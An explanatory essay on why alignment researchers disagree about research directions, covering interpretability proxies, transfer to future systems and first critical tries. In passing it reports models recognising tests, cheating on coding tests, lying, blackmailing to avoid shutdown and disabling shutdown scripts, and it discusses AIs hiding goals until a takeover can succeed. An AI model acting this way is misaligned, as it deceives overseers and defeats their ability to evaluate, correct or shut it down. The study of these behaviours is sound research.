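# Why alignment researchers keep disagreeing about what to work on: the missing test on future AI systems

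## What research taste is and what would test it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them. Alignment researchers in AI companies, universities, government institutes and small nonprofits disagree about which lines of research to pursue. Some of these disagreements have lasted years among people who read each other's papers and accept most of the same results. One explanation is that nobody can yet run the experiment that would show who chose well, because the systems these researchers worry about most, AIs more capable than people and able to escape correction, do not exist.

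One example is a dispute within mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. These programs, which underlie today's language models, learn from data rather than follow rules that a programmer wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such a network learns but not what it learns, so its makers cannot simply look up why it behaves as it does. Two researchers in this branch, each with a year to spend, might choose different projects. One, the reverse-engineer, wants to trace exactly which internal parts produce a network's behaviour until the account is complete. The other, the pragmatist, wants to take a capable existing model, pick a behaviour that worries people, and first try the methods that take the least effort, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

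Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, makes the reverse-engineer's case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal opinion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, makes the pragmatist's case. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems where it can use current models to check whether it is making progress. Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's essay, so the disagreement isn't due to ignorance of the other side.

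They also know the same results. A 2022 paper traced one simple behaviour of a language model to more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), but its explanation omitted entire other parts of the network. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen far smaller parts, though in models that it trained from scratch to be easier to read. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the idea of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

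Gao looks at the record of reverse-engineering and sees plenty of progress. Nanda's team looks at it and is disappointed.

Gao and Nanda's team both ultimately care about the *target system*, the future AI on which an alignment method has to work, rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or any other current model. The target system is typically more capable than its overseers. *Direct feedback* would be an observed result showing whether the method worked on that system. Gao expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to look very different from current models. Nanda's team expects future models to differ in kind from today's, and says that researchers can rarely study their real goal directly. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this shared premise. Gao wants knowledge that will still apply when the models change, and compares the alternative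 to flipping settings in broken software until it runs, a repair that works until it fails without warning. Nanda's team concludes that researchers should use the best available stand-in and get some feedback from it, because researchers without feedback fool themselves.

A *proxy* is anything researchers can measure now in place of direct feedback. *Transfer* means that a result on the proxy also holds for the target system. Sonnet 4.5 served as a proxy for later models that will be even better at spotting tests, and it is uncertain whether subtracting one direction will work on those too. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that would score very well on the benchmark but miss strategic deception because it reacts only when a model openly writes that it should lie. The reverse-engineer uses proxies too. The small, specially trained networks in Gao's work stand in for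 large ones, and Gao guesses, but doesn't claim to have shown, that the techniques will extend to existing models. They would then have to extend again to the target. Nanda's team holds work on toy models to a higher standard because such work can end up describing quirks of the small artificial network being studied.

### Taste, and how researchers train it

The reverse-engineer and the pragmatist have to choose a project before they know how either will turn out. To do so, they rely on what researchers call taste. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, describes it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he distinguished it from technique, such as a chemist's skill with a pipette or a programmer's with a code editor. Nanda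 uses the word more broadly in *My Research Process*, for the judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, including which anomaly to chase and which experiment will be inconclusive. The sense that matters for the dispute is closer to Olah's. In this sense, *research taste* is a researcher's judgement, before seeing the results, about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing.

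A *research bet* is a commitment of time and money to one direction based on that judgement. Olah compares researchers to investors. Some work on ideas that everyone already rates highly and bring the result forward by a week or a month, which he considers valuable. Others try to beat the market by backing something that most of their colleagues undervalue. His own such bet was that people can really understand neural networks if they put in enough energy. Both sides of the interpretability dispute also talk about bets. Gao defends "big bets with big payoffs", and Nanda's team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several. The analogy is imperfect because an investor eventually learns what the shares were worth. An alignment researcher gets papers, jobs and further funding on the ordinary schedule, but can't see whether the bet itself succeeded until the target system exists.

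In ordinary research, people improve their taste by repeatedly choosing what to do, seeing the result and adjusting. Nanda compares this to training a network, which starts out badly set and needs many varied examples before it performs well. He advises researchers to write down a prediction, run the experiment, and then work out whether a miss came from luck, execution or the original judgement. How quickly they learn depends on how soon they get feedback, which takes minutes or days for the design of a single experiment but months and sometimes years for the choice of a problem. Olah similarly complains that testing an idea properly often takes months, so researchers get only a few chances each year to find out how good their taste is.

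Much of the practical advice offers ways around this shortage. Olah suggests listing ideas, asking a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and debating the disagreements. He also suggests watching what happens when other people publish the same ideas as one's own, since a researcher who brainstorms will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes the most common shortcut, which is to run a small experiment to decide whether a larger study is worth doing. This helps only if the outcome is not obvious beforehand and the researcher's expectation is accurate enough to act on.

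A mentor's rating is itself a proxy, and not everyone trusts it. Olah quotes the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy's remark that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees a good deal of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias. In most of machine learning, somebody finishes the project and the mentor's 7 out of 10 can be compared with the result. In alignment, the mentor has seen no more results from the target system than the student has.

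The feedback loop still works for some questions in interpretability. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features that a person may be able to name. For months the team judged its progress by how closely the features reconstructed the original activity, and learned little, because nobody could say what a given amount of error meant. The team also made a prediction it could check, that a classifier built on these features should hold up better on unfamiliar data. The classifier mostly did not. The technique did prove good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Given these mixed results, the team reduced its work on the technique.

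### What a test could score

People who ask whether a piece of alignment research worked may mean several things, one of which is whether the finding is true. Suppose the reverse-engineer claims that six parts of a network produce a behaviour. Anyone can check this by replacing the activity of every other part with its average value and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Such tests have limits. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work upwards. The choice of pass mark also matters. Kanke had AI agents propose and run small experiments, four of which tested the same question about a decoding method. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed, although the AI reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis.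 Researchers can still argue out these problems using data they have.

They may also be asking whether the method works on present models. The subtraction on Sonnet 4.5 did, at least in part, although the people who did it had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model. A method can be useful now even if what it tells researchers about the model is partly false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post critical of Google DeepMind's approach, warns that a field which claims to track both understanding and intervention will in practice track only the one it can put numbers on. Its example is a technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. The description may be useful for monitoring and still include thoughts that the activity does not contain. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, revealed real structure, such as features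 that track whether a model knows facts about a given person or place, but did worse than simpler methods on several practical tasks.

Or they may be asking whether the research direction helped with the target system. Suppose the reverse-engineer has found a circuit that passes every check, and the pragmatist has an intervention that is easy to apply and works on the newest models. The intervention could fail once a model no longer represents "this is a test" in one removable direction. The reverse-engineer could also finish the full account of the network years after anyone needed it. Both researchers can collect evidence from proxies about whether their work will help the target system, but they cannot observe the result.

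Of these questions, only the one about the target system lacks a test, for two reasons. The first is that the system does not exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton observe in *TASTE* that research on misalignment often has to forecast the risks of future systems without any ground truth for evaluating the work. The second reason would remain even if the system existed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely place an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. In most fields, *iteration*, meaning trying a design, seeing what fails and correcting it, catches errors that reviewers miss, but here the failure that would reveal the error could itself be the catastrophe.

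The interpretability literature still reflects this gap. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate orientations. They find it unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are adequate for the failures that other methods handle badly, and they list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute borrow a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp* task has clear criteria on which experts agree, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A *fuzzy* task lacks them, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good, for example when deciding what a paper implies. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy. People can readily see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the criteria are hard to specify.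 The trouble comes with fuzzy tasks that people also systematically misjudge, and Bowkis and colleagues include choosing between research directions among these. Checking the six-part circuit is fairly crisp, at least once people have agreed on the check. Choosing to spend the year on circuits is fuzzy. When Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers to score the same proposals, the scores at first agreed about as often as chance would predict. Choosing a direction is fuzzy in every science, but other sciences usually produce a later result from which people can learn whether they chose well.

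### The explanation in two parts

The explanation for the long disputes combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that there is no direct feedback on alignment methods, because nobody has observed a method succeed or fail on the system it is meant for. The second is that the disputes last because this feedback is missing. A reader may accept the first claim and reject the second.

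There are decent grounds for doing so even within the interpretability dispute. Nanda's team wants its work to produce results within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence is two to five years away. One commenter who sides with Gao writes that he and the other camp would hardly differ over how promising the existing projects are, but he thinks "promising" should cover work that could lead somewhere after a decade of effort. On that account, the two sides disagree about deadlines. A defender of the causal claim will answer that a deadline is also a guess about the target system. That seems fair, though it stretches the claim. Another commenter doubts that full understanding is attainable but still wants the field to keep most of Gao's projects, and suspects that the two sides would hardly differ on what to do. If that is right, some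 of the apparent dispute is the field dividing its effort among approaches, and only a decisive test would make it stop.

Habit may also explain some of the disagreement. Olah notes that collaborators and advisers strongly influence a researcher's taste, and that many people start on a problem through circumstance and then find it hard to leave. This also happens in fields with excellent tests.

If the causal claim is right, disputes that present models can settle should close reasonably quickly, and those that stay open should be about whether findings carry over to future systems. The sparse-autoencoder episode fits because the team made a prediction about unfamiliar data, saw it fail and moved its effort elsewhere. The disagreement between Gao and Nanda's team over how far reverse-engineering has already come fits less well. It concerns results that both sides can already see, and a test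 on a future system might not end it.

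## The view that disputes last because the real test is missing

On this view, alignment disputes last because researchers can't yet test their ideas on the future AI systems those ideas are meant for. Engineers who disagree about a design can usually build it and see what breaks. Whoever was wrong then has to fix the design or drop it, which ends the argument.

John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), grants that iteration works well in most technical fields. If it works for alignment too, he thinks humanity probably survives, "so long as we can see the problems and iterate on them". He concludes that AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where iteration fails, and he wants researchers to concentrate on those worlds. His argument identifies where the danger would lie, but not how probable those worlds are. It is also a reason to work on them only if the work has some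 chance of helping, and most technical progress has come from the iteration he assumes has failed there.

When Wentworth wrote, people already knew that the loop could break if AI improved so suddenly that the first system past the jump had to be right straight away, or if an AI behaved well in order to deceive its makers. He spends more time on more ordinary failures. In one example, an executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on human ratings works the same way, fixing some problems and leaving the ones that raters overlook. The zero rate of misbehaviour that Anthropic measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles his dashboard, although in that case the reassuring number came from the model's skill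 at spotting tests.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works and the plans spread, but nobody has thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. His real example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would not have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to appear.

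Someone who asks an expert, or another AI, still has to judge which one to trust. People who can't program have trouble telling good programmers from bad ones, and Wentworth thinks people forget how far this applies to other fields. Those who can't see that they chose the wrong expert can't correct the choice. A student or funder deciding between two schools of alignment research is in this position, because neither school has a track record on future AI systems.

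Wentworth takes his last reason from another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. A campaigner can learn by experiment which pitch persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Working out what people want is part of the alignment problem, so this difficulty would remain even after the target system existed.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the starkest version of the argument in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into the period before an AI is powerful enough to kill people or resist correction, and the period after. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment done in the first period has to hold in the second, so developers can't thoroughly test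 their methods "in the real conditions that matter", however many experiments they run on weaker systems. Their argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap with a co-worker called Bob. To find out whether Bob would abuse the powers of a national dictator, his colleagues could make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence about what he would do with an army. Developers could similarly try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to seize power, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI dumb enough to believe in fake weapons would differ from the one that later encounters real weapons. A good theory of how AIs think might connect the two cases, but nobody would have tested it on AIs that could really seize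 power. The theory would also have to predict how such minds change as they grow more capable or build smarter successors.

They add a thought experiment about physics. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newtonian mechanics would have an enormous number of successful predictions supporting their theory and only a few small anomalies against it, such as one in Mercury's orbit. They would still fail, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. Even a large number of successes under one set of conditions doesn't establish how well a theory will work under another.

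Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers can learn from present systems, though critics often take their argument to mean the opposite. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, another page of the supplement, they write that existing models already contain enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades. Their main concern is the lack of a second attempt. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had already written that he considered none of the difficulties he listed impossible to solve, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

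Yudkowsky's most recent statement, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), is largely about space probes. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, 330 days into its flight and three days before it would have entered orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in zero gravity during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had earlier probes to learn from, test chambers on Earth, and exact knowledge of the relevant physics. Yudkowsky accepts that the probe would have failed sooner without these, but they were not enough to get it to Mars. He thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

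Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) separates several claims that the phrase "first critical try" often runs together. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who drinks deadly poison can't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Having no second chance is therefore alarming only if there is some reason to expect failure. People do sometimes get complicated things right the first time (his example is the moon landing) by practising where the stakes are lower and the conditions are similar enough. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry is that such practice won't teach people enough about AI, for example because the AIs will be working against attempts to learn their motives. That claim needs its own argument. A later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the fundamental problem "generalization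 without room for mistakes". People need AIs to reject catastrophic options, but they can't safely test for this directly.

Carlsmith also asks whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to the moment when AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all humans if they try. He thinks people could plausibly keep any single AI from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Stopping a group of AIs from reaching it together is harder, since people may need some powerful AIs to hold others in check. He adds that nobody will necessarily know when the moment has come. If he is right, even a real test that goes well might settle little, since researchers could not easily tell whether the AIs held back because an alignment method worked or because they never had a real chance to take power.

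Some critics of the book argue that gradual progress removes the problem. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to one reviewer, quotes her view that slow and continuous progress means "more than one shot at the goal". In the discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book answered that continuous motion between the two periods "does not change the need to generalize across them". Yudkowsky makes the same point with the German invasion of France in 1940. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but the French still had no time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild their defences. Gradual progress gives researchers more chances to learn, but it can still end in a step that nobody has tested. How much they can learn depends on how fast the systems change and how closely each one resembles the next.

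### What ordinary research loses

Bowkis and colleagues apply a similar argument to everyday alignment research. A team that wants a more capable model trains one, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. Alignment researchers have no such score, so they have to interpret the results of honesty tests and other proxies.

Scientists have often been bad at such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without supporting evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Physics advanced anyway, because later work corrected earlier errors. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, it might come only after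 a harmful deployment. Until then, they write, researchers might be unable to tell whether the field's results are mostly right or mostly wrong.

The history of the aether is also a reason to doubt that the missing test fully explains these disputes. Physicists could run experiments on light throughout the nineteenth century, but the mistaken idea that light travels through an aether still survived for decades until someone devised the right experiment.

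### Experience without results

If nobody can run the test, people might hope to settle disputes by deferring to the researchers with the best judgement. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise: a failure to disagree* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such trust is reasonable. Kahneman was known for showing how flawed human judgement is, and Klein for studying professionals whose intuitions are often very good. The paper sets out their common ground.

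They concluded that intuition becomes reliable only where the environment is regular, with stable links between cues a person can identify and what happens next. The person also needs a chance to learn those links through long practice and quick, unequivocal feedback. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance, as in poker, where the best moves reliably improve a player's prospects. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise tie expertise to immediate and accurate feedback, and note that experience can supply such feedback only when the task is predictable.

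A senior alignment researcher meets these conditions for some judgements, such as whether a student's experiment will be inconclusive. But she could choose research directions for twenty years without any correction from the future AI systems her work is meant for, so seniority alone doesn't show that she chooses well. Her confidence is no better guide, since Kahneman and Klein found that people without real expertise usually don't know they lack it.

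Through reviews and job offers, colleagues train a researcher to choose what they would choose. Two groups could each train their members carefully this way and still drift apart, with nothing to bring them back together. That would produce long disputes between schools rather than scattered individual opinions.

Kahneman and Klein studied intuition, however, and much of the argument among alignment researchers is explicit. A researcher who lays out premises that others can check isn't asking them to trust her hunches. Their finding applies to the part of choosing what to work on that she can't put into an argument, which is much of what researchers mean by taste.

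### A worked illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a missing test could keep two reasonable people disagreeing even as evidence accumulates.

Researchers A and B both want to know whether an alignment method works on the target system, but they can test it only on proxies. Let r be the probability that proxy results transfer, and assume that either all of them transfer or none do. If they transfer, a method that works passes each test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 9% of the time. If they don't transfer, both kinds of method pass 90% of the time, so a pass is no evidence that the method works.

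Now suppose that the method passes n tests in a row. A working method does this with probability 0.9^n whether or not the results transfer. A method that doesn't work does it with probability r × 0.09^n + (1 − r) × 0.9^n. Dividing the probability for the working method by the probability for the other gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the passes should multiply a researcher's odds that the method works:

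likelihood ratio = 1/(r × 0.1^n + 1 − r)

Each further pass shrinks 0.1^n but doesn't change 1 − r, so the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − r). Researcher A starts 80% confident in the method and sets r at 0.8, for a ceiling of 5. Researcher B starts 20% confident and sets r at 0.1, for a ceiling of about 1.1. The table shows their final confidence, and what it would be if both were certain of transfer.

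| Passes in a row | A, with r = 0.8 | B, with r = 0.1 | Gap in points | A, with r = 1 | B, with r = 1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 1 | 93.5% | 21.6% | 72 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26 |
| 2 | 95.1% | 21.7% | 73 | 99.8% | 96.2% | 4 |
| No limit | 95.2% | 21.7% | 73 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When r = 1, the proxy is as good as the real test, and two passes nearly end the dispute. With the researchers' own values of r, the same results widen the dispute, though neither researcher makes a mistake. Almost all of the change comes from the first pass. Even if both had started at 50% and differed only about transfer, unlimited passes would leave A at 83% and B at 53%, so the evidence would have created a disagreement about the method.

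If the method instead failed two tests in a row, A would drop to about 6% and B to about 3%. The illustration assumes that a proxy that doesn't transfer is easy to pass, so a failure is unlikely unless the method is bad. On these assumptions, disputes should end when a method fails on current models but could continue indefinitely when it succeeds. The sparse-autoencoder episode followed this pattern. The pattern would not hold for a method that nobody can fairly test on weak systems, because its supporters could dismiss failures too.

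The ceiling exists because all the results depend on the same fact about transfer, not because each test is weak. If each result had its own independent one-in-ten chance of transferring, ten passes would lift B to 39% and fifty would lift it above 96%. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem with an imagined set of ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI agent is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Someone who counts the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten assume the same theory of what drives the agent's behaviour, and that theory is wrong, they fail together, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

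Shared assumptions can be hard to find. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are obviously linked, but Bowkis and colleagues also worry about biases common to the human reviewers, and about AI research agents with the same weights and training data. A link can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues are writing about research done by AI agents, but human researchers who share a set of methods could produce ten linked papers just as easily.

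### How much feedback is enough

One objection is that feedback comes in degrees. Some fields get faster and clearer results than others, and researchers can sometimes turn a problem that seemed untestable into one they can study with toy cases and counterexamples. In the discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, one participant agreed that conditions in which mistakes kill people differ from conditions in which they don't, but thought the two might be similar in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

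The illustration allows for this, since r can take any value between 0 and 1. If B adopted A's r of 0.8 but kept the original doubts about the method, unlimited passes would take B to 56% and narrow the gap to 40 points. An r of 0.9 would take B to 71%. No number of passes would bring B to 90% unless r were above 0.97. Partial feedback can therefore narrow a dispute considerably, but a sceptic who starts as low as B will remain unconvinced unless transfer is close to certain.

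Much of the argument about first critical tries is already about r, though few people put it that way. One commenter on *Irretrievability* wrote that the dispute had to be "a quantitative disagreement about how much transfer" there would be, and that Yudkowsky's essay did not specify the amount. Another expects the probability of catastrophe to depend substantially on preparation with weaker AIs, including how similar they are to the stronger ones. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied that people learn something, and that the question is whether they learn enough.

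These exchanges have gone on since at least 2022 among people who mostly accept that there will be a critical try. In the discussion of the book, one participant had to guess how likely another thought it was that conditions After would be substantially different, and could trace their disagreement only to "a brute difference in intuition". This is roughly what we would expect if disputes last because the real test is missing. But a large share of the 2026 thread was about whether people had misrepresented each other's positions, which no experiment on a superintelligence would settle.

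The other objection is that researchers can learn r, though not from further passes. In the illustration, an endless run of passes would lower A's trust in the proxies from 80% to 76% and B's from 10% to 2%. B doubts the method, so when it passes every time, B concludes that the tests are too easy. To learn r, researchers need cases in which they know both the proxy result and what later happened on the system the proxy stood for. People who think today's models already provide the test look for such cases by comparing one model generation with the next.

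Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that all these comparisons fall on the Before side. They measure transfer between systems that people could still correct, and someone has to judge whether the estimate holds for a system that people can't correct. One commenter on *Irretrievability*, drawing on research into forecasting, argued that forecasters can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who claims that one future step will differ crucially from all the earlier ones needs to justify that claim.

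Yudkowsky and Soares argue that After is the first time an AI can expect a takeover to succeed. This matters most for an AI that wants power and has the patience to behave well until it can win. For a flaw that a model doesn't try to hide, such as flattering its users, r could be high, because the flaw might look much the same in a weak system and a strong one. For deliberate concealment, r could be close to zero. Two researchers who disagree about which danger matters more will therefore give the same experiment a different r.

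## The view that today's models already provide the test

Many researchers think experiments on current models can settle a good part of the argument about transfer, because they expect the first dangerous AI systems to resemble the ones people already use. If they are right, developers can try a method on today's models, see where it fails, fix it and test it again as the models improve. Disputes would then last mostly because researchers had measured the wrong things or had not measured anything.

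### From a hope in 2023 to a record in 2026

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of this position. The company wrote that rapid progress is hard without close contact with the thing being studied, and that experiments on AI models were its main source of ground truth. It also thought the models had to be large, because large models differ in kind from small ones, the most serious problems might appear only near human level, and some safety methods can't work on small models. Anthropic admitted that a company studying the most capable models may speed up the technology it worries about.

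Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard alignment would be. It described a range from optimistic worlds, in which existing techniques are largely enough, to pessimistic ones, in which nobody can control an AI broadly more capable than people. It said experiments would help show which world this is, and that a key sign of a pessimistic one would be safety techniques that kept failing. But in the same document, which it wrote to defend experiments, Anthropic also made the argument about the missing test, conceding that the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

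*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is gloomy about the state of the field but expresses the same hope. The essay treats the alignment of superhuman systems as a machine-learning problem on which people can do "real science" as models advance. Jan Leike gave a reason for expecting this to work in a 2023 interview, quoted in the collection *Lessons from Jan Leike*. He thought that aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier than aligning a superintelligence. If developers can align each new generation in turn, they may never have to solve the harder problem all at once.

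When Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, he could point to evidence from existing models. He had been nervous for part of 2025 because developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and some early results looked bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in experiments to avoid shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about these concerns, but says they did not hold up well.

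Leike changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing, in which one AI model plays out a scenario and tries to make the model under test misbehave, and another judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. He attributes most of the improvement to simple changes in training. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) agrees that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, but warns that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes.

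Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who wrote that post, and Leike both treat superintelligence as a further problem. Leike thinks people may not have to solve it themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They can still read and check the work of a human-level researcher. He expects models to reach that level through a series of small improvements, so safeguards can improve along with them.

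### How Google DeepMind's team chooses a test

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind turned this general outlook into a procedure. A project starts with a North Star, the team's term for an intermediate goal that would help artificial general intelligence go well, such as being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. The team then looks for a proxy task, an objective task on a current model that tracks progress towards the North Star. For hidden goals, researchers can train a model to have a goal they know, then ask colleagues who don't know it to find it.

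The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success would make its researchers think they had moved closer to the North Star. If not, they need another task. The team applies this test to other people's work and to its own favourites. It thinks the hidden-goal game was great work but a far from perfect proxy, because the investigators received documents that included some obviously suspicious ones from the model's training. Some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate search, which might not work on a real hidden goal. The team also thinks researchers could reasonably put off work on lie detection until they have better examples of models lying of their own accord.

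This test is useful for a team that wants to be honest with itself, but it can't settle disagreements between teams, because whether success should change someone's mind depends on how likely they think the result is to transfer to future systems. Someone who doubts that anything learned from current models will hold for a superintelligence could apply the same test and reject nearly every proxy task.

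The team also lets researchers start from curiosity instead of a task, but tells them to set a time limit in advance. Its own projects aim for two weeks. Every few days, researchers should ask themselves what the big idea is. When the time is up, they should look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real, and move on if they can't find one. They may extend the limit once. Nanda argues that the limit is needed because most things a researcher could try are not fruitful, so researchers need a way to abandon them quickly.

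The check also has to measure something that matters outside interpretability. Suppose researchers find a feature in a model that seems to represent being in a test. The team considers showing that the feature affects the model's output to be weaker evidence than showing that changing the model's internal activity makes it blackmail people more often.

The team also tells researchers to begin with the simplest method. In one of its own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They tested the guess by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and Gemini then always complied. They stopped there, without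 using any elaborate interpretability tools.

Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. Google DeepMind's team couldn't look inside those models, so it could only speculate that models specialised for coding treat the script as a puzzle. The team's earlier explanation may have been right for Gemini but incomplete for models trained differently.

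### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to do

The team's best evidence for its procedure is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. While a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, the activations. A single number usually plays a part in many concepts, so reading the list one entry at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

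x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant, and each d is a direction in the model's internal activity. Each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and most of them are zero for any given piece of text. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If people could name the features behind every activation, much of interpretability would become easier.

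In April 2024 Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling the method to larger models and doing more basic science on it. It judged new designs by their sparsity, meaning the number of features active at a time, and by how well the model still predicts text when researchers replace its real activations with the reconstruction. In a hypothetical example, a model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 when researchers delete the activations and 2.4 when they use the reconstruction. The reconstruction has then recovered (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2), or 95%, of the lost performance. Allowing more active features raises that figure but makes the result harder to interpret. The team considered a design better if it recovered more at the same sparsity, and it found some that did.

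A perfect score would have been informative, but nobody expected one. A score of 95% was hard to act on, because the missing 5% might be noise or might contain the computation that decides whether the model deceives its user. There was some reason to fear that the missing part mattered, because larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had left out.

### What the task comparisons showed

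The team's prediction about unfamiliar data failed when it tried the method on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differ from the training examples. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The probe performed better and needs little compute.

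In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for other uses for the method. It seemed promising at first for spotting misleading patterns in data, for finding poor-quality datasets and for probes that use several pieces of text together, but in each case they got similar results with simple alternatives. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also conclude that reconstruction error, one of the two scores by which the team had judged its progress in 2024, may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

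These two studies are not independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. Another group did find that sparse autoencoders made better classifiers for personal information, though they did worse when the data was only in English. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that the method is useful elsewhere.

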